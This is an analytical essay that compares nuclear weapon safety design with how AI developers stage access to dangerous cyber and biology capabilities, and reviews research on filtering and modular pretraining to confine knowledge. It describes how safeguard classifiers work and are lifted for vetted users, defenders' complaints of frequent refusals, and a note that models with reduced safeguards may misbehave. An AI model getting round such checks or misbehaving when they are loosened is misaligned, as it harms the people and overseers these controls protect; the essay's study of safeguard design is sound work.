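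Plummer and Greenwood call this a fatal flaw, because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit might cause further damage and make the weapon less predictable. They write that the engineers were expecting the accident to "manufacture" a safety device out of charred insulation and melted solder. The designers were relying on luck, whereas a fail-safe fuze is designed and tested to fail safely.

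Sandia formed a safety department in the late 1960s, and its engineers began to burn and crush components to see what happened. Weaver says the results shocked even them. They collected damaged parts to show managers and defence officials. But according to the National Security Archive, when Sandia pressed in 1974 to retire or modify seven air-delivered weapons, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed.

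### One in a million, given an accident

In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, set numerical limits that remain essentially unchanged. In normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident or other abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million. Both limits apply before the crew sends the signal that prepares the weapon for use. Any nuclear explosion above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT counts as a detonation, even if it is far too small to be of military use.

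The National Security Archive's 2014 account describes the limit for accidents as an annual risk for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, but the wording that Weaver quotes applies to each accident or exposure. The difference matters because some agencies had been including the low probability of a crash in their figures. Under Walske's wording, engineers must assume that the crash has already happened, so they can't use the rarity of crashes to make an unsafe bomb look safe.

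American weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each accident had exposed one weapon that just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about 1 in 31,000. But 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the chance of one is below about 9 percent per accident, and some of those weapons had no capsule inside and could not have produced a nuclear detonation. The safety department recognised that too few weapons had been in accidents to support a useful estimate, and that engineers could not list every accident that might happen.

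### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's answer was to design weapons that would fail safely without anyone having to predict the accident. The approach rests on three principles.

Engineers isolate the components that could start a nuclear detonation by enclosing them in a strong barrier that keeps energy out. A barrier with no opening would make the weapon safe but useless, so the barrier has an opening that stays shut until an authorised crew wants the weapon to work. A rugged mechanism called a strong link controls the opening and is designed to survive an accident in its safe position. Most weapons have two strong links of different types.

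Incompatibility keeps an accident from opening the strong link. Ordinary electrical power, which is plentiful in a damaged aircraft, could operate the older switches. A strong link responds only to a complex pattern, which fire, lightning or broken wiring is extremely unlikely to produce. The pattern also conveys human intent, which the sensors at Goldsboro could not detect. Weaver notes that the weapon does not store the pattern until the crew deliberately arms it. A small part of late assembly survives, since something essential is still missing until shortly before use. But the missing part is now information, which is much easier to copy than a plutonium capsule.

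Inoperability deals with accidents too severe for the barrier. Jet fuel can burn hot enough to weaken almost any material, so designers include a weak link, a component that the weapon needs and that will fail first. In a fire, it might melt well before the barrier or the strong links give way. By the time energy can get in, the weapon can no longer produce a nuclear explosion.

The order of failure therefore matters more than how long any component survives. Donnell says the design must remain safe even in accidents nobody considered, provided the weapon becomes permanently inoperable before isolation fails. This order is easier to support with evidence than a forecast of everything that might happen in a crash, because engineers can measure a material's melting point.

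Designers still need several independent safety subsystems to reach one in a million, for the same reason that a fuze needs two independent safety features. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that limited space inside weapons has sometimes prevented full independence. Donnell warns that testing alone cannot establish safety, because a realistic test destroys the hardware and no number of tests could cover every accident.

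Adoption was slow because nearly every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed some alteration to meet the new principles, and both the Defense Department and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for it. Most of the improvement came as new weapons replaced old ones. Weaver reports that in 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the approach, only half the stockpile had it.

### Locks and second people

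None of these devices was meant to stop a person who knew how to operate the weapon. A 1958 study by an Air Force safety group included a standard warning that someone with enough knowledge, equipment and time could deliberately detonate any warhead the group had examined. The main protection against this was physical security. Civilian custodians had provided another because they could withhold the capsule, but they lost that ability when weapons were built sealed.

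The gap became more worrying when the United States placed weapons with allied forces in Europe. According to Stevens, analysts assessed the risk of unauthorised use by considering particular threats instead of calculating a probability.

The permissive action link, the coded lock on a complete weapon, grew out of work on accidents. Sandia had designed a coded switch that could protect demolition charges. Soldiers place these charges by hand, so there is no launch or fall for a sensor to detect. Around the end of 1960, Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory, who had accompanied a congressional committee concerned about custody, realised that the switch could also prevent unauthorised use. Some official studies advised against any such hardware on the grounds that guards and procedures were enough, but President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons supporting NATO on 6 June 1962.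 The armed services had insisted on calling the device "permissive" instead of "prescribed", which reflected their dispute with civilian officials over control.

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Stevens traces it partly to Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, an Air Force officer who argued that hardware alone could not provide enough safety and that the behaviour of the people around the weapon also mattered. Under the rule, a disturbed or disloyal person needs an accomplice, and a colleague may notice an honest mistake. The rule is weaker against two people who agree to break it, or who both believe the same false order. Bomber designers applied the same idea by adding a cockpit switch that a second crew member had to use to confirm the intention to release a weapon.

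Sandia kept safety devices and coded locks separate in the weapon and assigned them to separate departments. One reason is that the two should open at different times, so a single device would compromise either safety or readiness. A safety device should open as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, while a coded lock should open soon after authorisation arrives so that the crew is ready to act.

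The first weapon with the new safety hardware was a bomb on alert with F-4 aircraft in Europe, but the ageing F-4 could not send the required signal in flight. The ground crew could either send the signal before take-off or bypass the safety device. Stevens argued for sending it as late as possible, when the crew entered the code for the lock. The Air Force chose to bypass the device during loading, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert without one of their two safety features.

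### The cost of readiness

The cheapest way to reduce the danger was to change how the armed forces handled the weapons. Another B-52 crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, and the United States cancelled the airborne alert programme the next day. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) notes that no accident since then had scattered plutonium from an American weapon. Safer designs had begun to enter the stockpile in that period, but bombers had also stopped carrying armed weapons around the clock. In 1990 the defense secretary banned loading one type of nuclear missile onto alert bombers in peacetime. Like the earlier practice of keeping the capsule apart from the bomb, the ban relied on separation, this time of the complete weapon from the aircraft.

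In a 1987 Sandia review quoted by the National Security Archive, R. N. Brodie wrote that physical separation had once provided safety in a "visible and almost absolute manner". The perceived need to keep weapons fully assembled on combat-ready systems meant that the United States could no longer claim "in an absolute sense" to take every action to ensure their safety. Some probability of an unintended detonation would remain as long as assembled weapons existed, and while they were on alert, preventing one would depend mainly on their design.

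Keeping a device's parts separate delays its use, so whether separation is acceptable depends on how long the user can wait. An air force could accept thirty minutes of assembly in the bomb bay if it expected a long warning, but not if it feared a surprise attack. The House committee, writing as the Cold War ended, concluded that the right balance between military effectiveness and safety changes with the strategic situation. AI developers face a similar question about how quickly an authorised user needs a restricted capability. For example, a hospital under attack through a newly discovered software flaw can wait less time than a laboratory planning next year's experiments.

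## How do AI companies restrict a dangerous capability and widen access in stages?

OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several fluent paragraphs. In February the company published a small version with 124 million weights. It held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Two intermediate sizes followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two graduate students had published their own version of the largest model. The nine months gave researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how to detect it, but OpenAI probably couldn't have kept the capability scarce for much longer.

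Each GPT-2 release was irreversible because anyone could download the weights. The 2026 programmes involve hosted models, and the group of permitted users grows with each stage. A company can also reverse a stage. In June 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models for every customer. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported their return on 1 July.

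### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and released it only to a chosen group under a scheme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's policy analysis *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program". Anthropic's reason, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

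Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defence, mainly to find flaws in their own code before attackers did. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage for the work.

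Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at finding flaws to its broader skill at understanding and changing complex software. If that is right, the company had no separate component to withhold, and the simplest way to restrict the skill was to restrict the whole model. People outside the programme therefore could not use it for harmless work either.

By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company chose them based on how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements before they got access.

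General sale had to wait for safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it did not yet have such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with its safeguards on. The members of Glasswing received the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

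Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. They check for cybersecurity work, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. In tests where no one tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks.

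Anthropic announced adequate safeguards a week after writing that nobody had any. It could probably do so because it gave up on precision for the time being. It tuned the classifiers to catch too much, so at first Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including harmless ones. This let the public use the model sooner, but without giving biologists its help with biology.

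Anthropic's early data showed a handover in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average includes people who only want help with a spreadsheet, so it is a poor guide to how often security researchers run into the safeguards. In April 2026, Helton described in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how he asked an earlier Claude model about new configuration options in a common programming tool. The service blocked the request and pointed him to a verification form.

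Biology raises the same difficulty. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without training for the task, but the same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore planned a second programme to give approved researchers the model with its biology safeguards removed and its cybersecurity safeguards still on. The same weights can thus provide different capabilities, depending on which classifiers are running. OpenAI also has a restricted biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

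Since August, Anthropic has also let more people use Claude Mythos 5's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. A customer of its Claude Security product chooses a body of code, Mythos scans it in the background, and the customer receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer has nowhere to type a request for an attack. Someone who had stolen code could still use the list to find its weaknesses, so the method depends on checking that customers scan only code they own.

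### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began with a wider group. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published on 5 February 2026, starts from the dual-use problem. A defender and an attacker can both ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", so filters that check only the wording will obstruct honest people. The programme therefore also uses information about the person making the request. Users who verified their identity faced fewer restrictions, and researchers who needed still more access could ask to join an invitation-only group.

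In April OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to be more willing to help with security work. Individuals proved their identity with a photograph of a government document, as Willison (2026) noted. According to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), companies applied through their account representative, and OpenAI was aiming for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

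GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It was meant to help defenders demonstrate that a flaw was real and simulate attacks on their own systems. Other members of the programme got a version of GPT-5.5 for tasks such as reviewing repairs. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos did so in 3 of 10. A difference of one run is too small to show which was stronger. The companies' release policies differed much more than these results. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to about 50 organisations.

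In August OpenAI reorganised its offer to cyber defenders into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had been complaining of frequent refusals, and that OpenAI had just delayed a forthcoming model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removed the filters that screen requests before they reach the general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the model could still refuse because OpenAI had trained it to. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model OpenAI had trained further to make it less likely to refuse.

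That training improved the model's skill much less, so Red users mainly gained a model that would do what they asked. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits (working attack programs). But Sol did best on a harder test of the same kind under the standard limit on steps, and it wrote better reports on the flaws it found.

### The terms in December 2026

Blue no longer reduces refusals on OpenAI's newest models. According to OpenAI, it still does so on GPT-5.6 Sol and the first GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, requires a separate approval in addition to Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher normally gets looser safeguards only on earlier models. OpenAI therefore stages access by model as well as by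 user, starting again with a smaller group for each stronger model.

After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then turn on a switch that is off by default. If the user forgets the switch, the safeguards stay in place, much as a fail-safe fuze stays safe when nothing happens. Permission and request come together just before use, the closest these programmes get to the timing of late assembly, although the capability is in the model throughout.

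Anthropic's current pair is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) confirms that they are again the same underlying model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the safety documentation, finds no difference except the safeguards. The two cost the same, and any paying customer can use Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most applications flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to the newer Opus 5.

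Fable and Mythos should perform alike outside the restricted subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 on a test of scientific work, and the company attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The same table shows that Opus 5.5, which is sold generally, scored 81.3 percent with its safeguards off on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model that Anthropic had released in September, scored 78.3. A capability that justifies a special programme can soon appear in an ordinary product, which then needs safeguards for it too.

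Cyber defenders apply for Mythos through a scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
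| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic requires more proof for higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government ID and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must also attest to background checks and tight control of its devices, and supply evidence that it does red-team work. The US government helps review every application for the top tier. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that existing members of Glasswing move into that tier without a new review.

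No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or damage in the physical world, and approval for cybersecurity work does not remove the biology safeguards. Anthropic normally keeps a record of all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

### One question from two people

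Suppose two people give an AI model the same public notice about a flaw in a web server and ask for a program that exploits the flaw, so they can test whether a repair works. One has an ordinary account, and nobody has checked who he is. The other works for a company that tests its clients' security.

The first user's request goes to Fable 5.2. A classifier flags it as a request for an exploit and routes it to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. The user may get general advice on installing the patch, or a refusal with a note about verification.

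The security tester's firm starts the approval process weeks before she sends her request. It shows an industry accreditation, names its team and receives Red Team Access. It also gets separate approval to work for clients, who may receive finished reports but may not use the model themselves. An administrator adds her to the right workspace. Her request then goes to Mythos 5.2, which has the same weights as Fable, and will probably get a full answer, although Anthropic warns that its safeguards still block some permitted work. With Defense Access she could have asked whether the flaw was real, but developing an exploit requires the tier above.

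OpenAI has measured how much the route matters. In August it gave several configurations a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting round a login, and counted how many each completed:

| Model and access | Safeguards still in place | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | Outside filters and the model's trained refusals | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | The model's trained refusals | 2.0% |
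| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Reduced refusals | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Further reduced refusals | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model refused nearly everything they would have stopped. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work. It also counts all completed requests, whether or not the answers were good. OpenAI published one example in which a user asked for a tool to get past a computer's protection for stored passwords. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, so even approved members of the most trusted group could not get an answer until August.

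### A guarded storehouse

Nearly all of these programmes control access through the service around the model. Glasswing changed who could use the model at all, Fable and Mythos differ in their classifiers, and Daybreak Blue removes filters. In each case the weights retain the full dangerous capability, and the company decides who may use it. This is more like guarding a store of finished munitions than keeping a detonator in a separate building.

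Anthropic keeps the weights of Mythos, so it can watch how customers use the model, whereas a storekeeper can't see what happens to dynamite after a customer takes it away. But Mythos and Fable are the same file of weights, so anyone who copied it would have both models without the classifiers.

Daybreak Red works partly through the model's weights. OpenAI's restricted model is a separate file from its public one, but it differs mostly in how readily it complies. Someone who stole the public file would still have most of the capability, and the trained refusals guarding it would be more like a lock than a missing part.

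Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is a small step towards real separation. SecurityWeek reports that the company avoided training the model directly on offensive hacking tasks. Its hacking skill improved anyway, which Anthropic attributes to general progress. The company therefore still uses classifiers to block exploit writing and simulated attacks, though it expected them to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's classifiers.

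The fourth possible barrier, in the environment where the model runs, is largely left to the customer. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards is riskier because people may misuse it and the model itself may misbehave. In August it advised users to run security work in isolated environments with no access to the open internet or sensitive systems. It also "strongly" encouraged using a setting in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the model takes them. Such advice protects careful customers, who perhaps need it least, whereas a munitions standard would make these precautions a condition of use.

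### A few organisations or many?

The argument for narrow access is that it gives partners time to repair flaws before attackers can use similar models to exploit them. Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A few partners can protect many people, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic also says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, so thousands of additional users might mostly have added to the backlog.

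However, Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The first 200 or so members of Glasswing were at most about one in a thousand of these. A hospital with old, locally modified software can't rely on Apple to repair it. Anthropic seems to have accepted the need for wider access in its later programmes, since anyone who can prove their identity and describe suitable security work may now apply for Defense Access.

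OpenAI argues for wide, verified access on the grounds that many suppliers will soon offer capable models, some with downloadable weights. Attackers will then have these models regardless, so making defenders wait only takes away time they could use to prepare. Verification also lets a company grant requests that it would have to refuse from an unverified user.

An identity check establishes who someone is but gives only indirect evidence of what they intend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every thousand people admitted is a bad actor. The chance of at least one among 200 members is about 18 percent. Among 10,000 members it is over 99.9 percent, and the expected number is ten. Honest members can also lose control of their accounts, and unauthorised people have already gained access to Mythos. A wide programme therefore has to assume that some of its users are hostile and depend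 on catching them after admission. This explains the emphasis on record-keeping and OpenAI's decision to require hardware security keys for individual members from September. Narrow programmes need the same precautions but can operate longer without them.

Both approaches also favour organisations that already have an advantage. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's largest technology companies. An established company can support its application for Red Team Access with an annual report or a security certificate, while a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a year-old registration, two certified testers and recent proof of work. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, so a competent defender may be denied access because of where they live. Security companies with access can build the models into their products, as OpenAI encourages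 in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), while competitors without access have to use weaker tools.

The companies can reply that the models protect more people than can use them, since software repairs reach even people who have never heard of Mythos. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Individuals can get first-tier access in about two days if the review meets its target. This is a fair answer to the worry that only large companies will be safe, but a weaker one to the worry about competition, because free repairs don't help a small firm that makes its living by finding flaws.

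It also doesn't change the AI companies' own role. Before selling GPT-5.6-Cyber to anyone, OpenAI used it to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one widely used operating system. OpenAI says it is working to get them fixed, but no outside body decided that OpenAI should be the first to know about them. The early nuclear capsules had a custodian independent of the armed forces, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI build the models, guard them, use them and sell access to them. An applicant Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic.

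## Can a dangerous capability be kept in a separate part of the model?

To separate a dangerous capability from the rest of the model, which the access programmes do not do, a developer would have to keep it out of the weights or confine it to a removable part. Researchers have tried both, mostly on models far smaller than the ones the companies sell.

### Leaving the material out

A language model learns about viruses by training on text about them. The most direct way to keep a subject out of the model is therefore data filtering, which removes documents on that subject before training begins.

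*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models by filtering their training data. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first stage of filtering searched every document for terms on a list and kept any document with fewer than two, about 92 percent of the total. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then checked the rest and kept those it judged harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

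The team then tested the models on harmless biology questions related to weapons. On the harder version of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The team saw no drop in scores on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

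An Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained only on documents that a classifier had judged free of harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On four-choice questions about such weapons, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. The study's reported 33 percent reduction is the share of the model's lead over guessing that filtering removed. If the models guessed whenever they lacked an answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 12 percent of the answers and the filtered model about 8 percent. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Because the unfiltered model had learned so few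 of the answers, the study is better evidence that filtering does little harm to other abilities than that it removes much dangerous knowledge.

Multiple-choice scores are also a rough measure. Both studies used the same public question set, and O'Brien's team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on its biology part. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

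Filtering depends on correctly judging which documents are dangerous. Chen and colleagues added a second check by the classifier that had done best in their trials, but the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the AI-written documents used in those trials were too unlike real ones. Finer filtering may help. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, tests a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Models with 1.8 billion weights trained this way needed 7,000 times as much computing to learn medicine as well as models trained on unfiltered data. The method also preserved knowledge of related fields better than document filtering did.

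O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, though they lacked the filtered knowledge, answered well when given a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, but the team suggests a use for it in a hosted one. The developer could keep sensitive reference material in a database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. The team did not build such a system, but it would be closer to late assembly than any other proposal for AI so far, because the knowledge would stay outside the model until an authorised person needed it. It would work only for capabilities that can be written down in documents. An outsider who found the same documents could also paste them into the prompt, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that this person could then read them without the model's help.

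The main drawback of filtering is that each filtered model has one fixed capability profile, so a developer who wants a version with virology and a version without it has to train twice. Covering every combination of four sensitive subjects, each either included or left out, would take 16 training runs. Removing a capability from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, would take far less compute, but so far it has tended to suppress the capability instead of erasing it, and a little further training brings it back.

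### Giving a subject its own place in the weights

In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the gradient gives the changes to its weights that would improve the prediction. Any text can change any weight, so knowledge of viruses ends up spread throughout the model.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of the changes that training makes to a model, depending on the text. In one experiment, they trained a model with 303 million weights and confined what it learned about the word "California" to one position in the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became linked to that position, although nobody had routed them there, an effect the team calls absorption. No developer can label every dangerous sentence in a training set, but absorption may also confine what the model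 learns from some of the sentences that the labels miss.

Dangerous text is hard to label accurately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. A developer has to choose between losing useful text and letting dangerous text through.

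An alternative to filtering the data is to train on everything and reserve a small set of weights for the unwanted subject. Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, let articles labelled as biology change only the reserved weights, and deleted those weights at the end. At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, which a filter lets through but the reserved weights can partly absorb. The method needed about 5 percent more computing to reach the same general knowledge.

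Shilov and colleagues also measured how much the rest of the model learns from unlabelled text. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as they would have from ordinary training on about one million tokens. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

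The developer can keep the full model and delete the reserved weights from a copy, so one training run yields a model for trusted users and another for everyone else.

### One core and several modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The research company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic and published it in July.

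A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block that transforms the numbers it receives. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds one small module beside it for each sensitive subject. If x stands for the numbers entering the block, then

output = m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x).

E₁ is the core, and E₂ to Eₙ are the modules. Each m is a switch, equal to 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is always 1. For a virologist, the developer turns on only the virology module, and each layer adds the outputs of the core and that module. With every module off, only the core contributes.

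A text's label determines which parts of the model learn from it. General text trains the core. In the main experiment, a randomly chosen module was also on for 20 percent of the general batches, so that the core would work about equally well whichever modules a customer had. On a virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, while the other modules stay off and learn nothing. The virology module always learns from the text, but the core learned from only half of the virology batches.

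Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version that freezes the core whenever virology text appears. That gives cleaner separation but a weaker model. In practice, the developer chooses how much sensitive text may reach the core, and the main experiment allowed a fair amount.

### How to read a compute ratio

Roland's team scored the models with a measure called the compute ratio. They first trained an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the text and recorded how its prediction error on each subject fell during training. For any other model, they looked up the point at which the baseline had made the same error:

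compute ratio = baseline training steps needed to match the model's error ÷ baseline training steps needed to reach its own final error.

A model scores 0.3 on virology if it predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 30 percent of the way through training. A score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained baseline, and a better model scores above 1. The score should be high for subjects that a customer should have and low for subjects that were removed.

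The measure makes subjects and model sizes comparable, but a score of 0.6 does not mean that the model has lost 40 percent of its knowledge. Models learn fastest early in training, so a baseline at 60 percent of its training is already close to its final performance. If, for illustration, the error falls in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, the error at 60 percent of training is only about 5 percent above the final error.

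A model that has never seen a subject doesn't score zero on it either, because grammar and general knowledge help it predict any text.

### Stories, viruses and source code

The team trained a model with 26 million weights on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, and gave four of the topics their own modules. One prompt described a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

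The average compute ratios show how close GRAM came to data filtering:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after a recovery attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Add-ons trained afterwards | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

To test recovery, the researchers briefly trained each model on the removed topics. The unlearned model nearly returned to the baseline level, which suggests that unlearning had not removed the knowledge. But even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics excluded from their training data, because children's stories have so much in common that leaving out one topic removes little information.

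The stories also show that a developer who wants the restricted version to know less must accept a somewhat worse version for trusted users. When the core never learned from the four topics, removed topics scored 0.69 and kept topics scored 0.88. When the core always learned from them, removed topics rose to 0.89 and kept topics to 1.04.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights. It was trained on 16 billion general tokens from web pages, scientific papers and program code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp code, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, both on the knowledge it kept and on the knowledge it removed. With the virology module on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology. Turning the module up from 0 to 1 raised that score steadily and left general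 performance unchanged, so a developer could also grant partial access.

GRAM needed one-fifth as much computing as filtering to produce five capability profiles, the core alone and the core with each of the four subjects. Filtering needed a full training run for each profile, whereas GRAM needed only one run, with the same amount of computing as the baseline. GRAM also worked with all four modules on at once, although that combination never occurred in training, and its performance on virology was no worse than with the virology module on alone. Roland and colleagues point out that turning the four modules on or off independently gives 16 profiles from a single run.

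Parts of a model don't always combine so well. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) used another method to restrict different parts of one model for different users. Restrictions that did little harm alone sometimes damaged general knowledge and fluency when combined, and the team proved that there is no general limit on such damage. A module that switches off reliably may also be useless when it is on. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) treats reliable shut-off and usefulness as separate claims about private modules added to finished models. The access boundary held, but a sealed test found no benefit from the modules, which makes them the equivalent of a dud weapon for a vetted user.

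The strongest alternative to GRAM in the main experiment was the add-on method. The team trained a core on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small attachment for each subject. This is closer to late assembly than GRAM is, because the developer never trains the core on the sensitive text and can make the attachments later, in a different place. The method did about as well as GRAM with one subject at a time, but with all four attachments on, performance fell in every subject.

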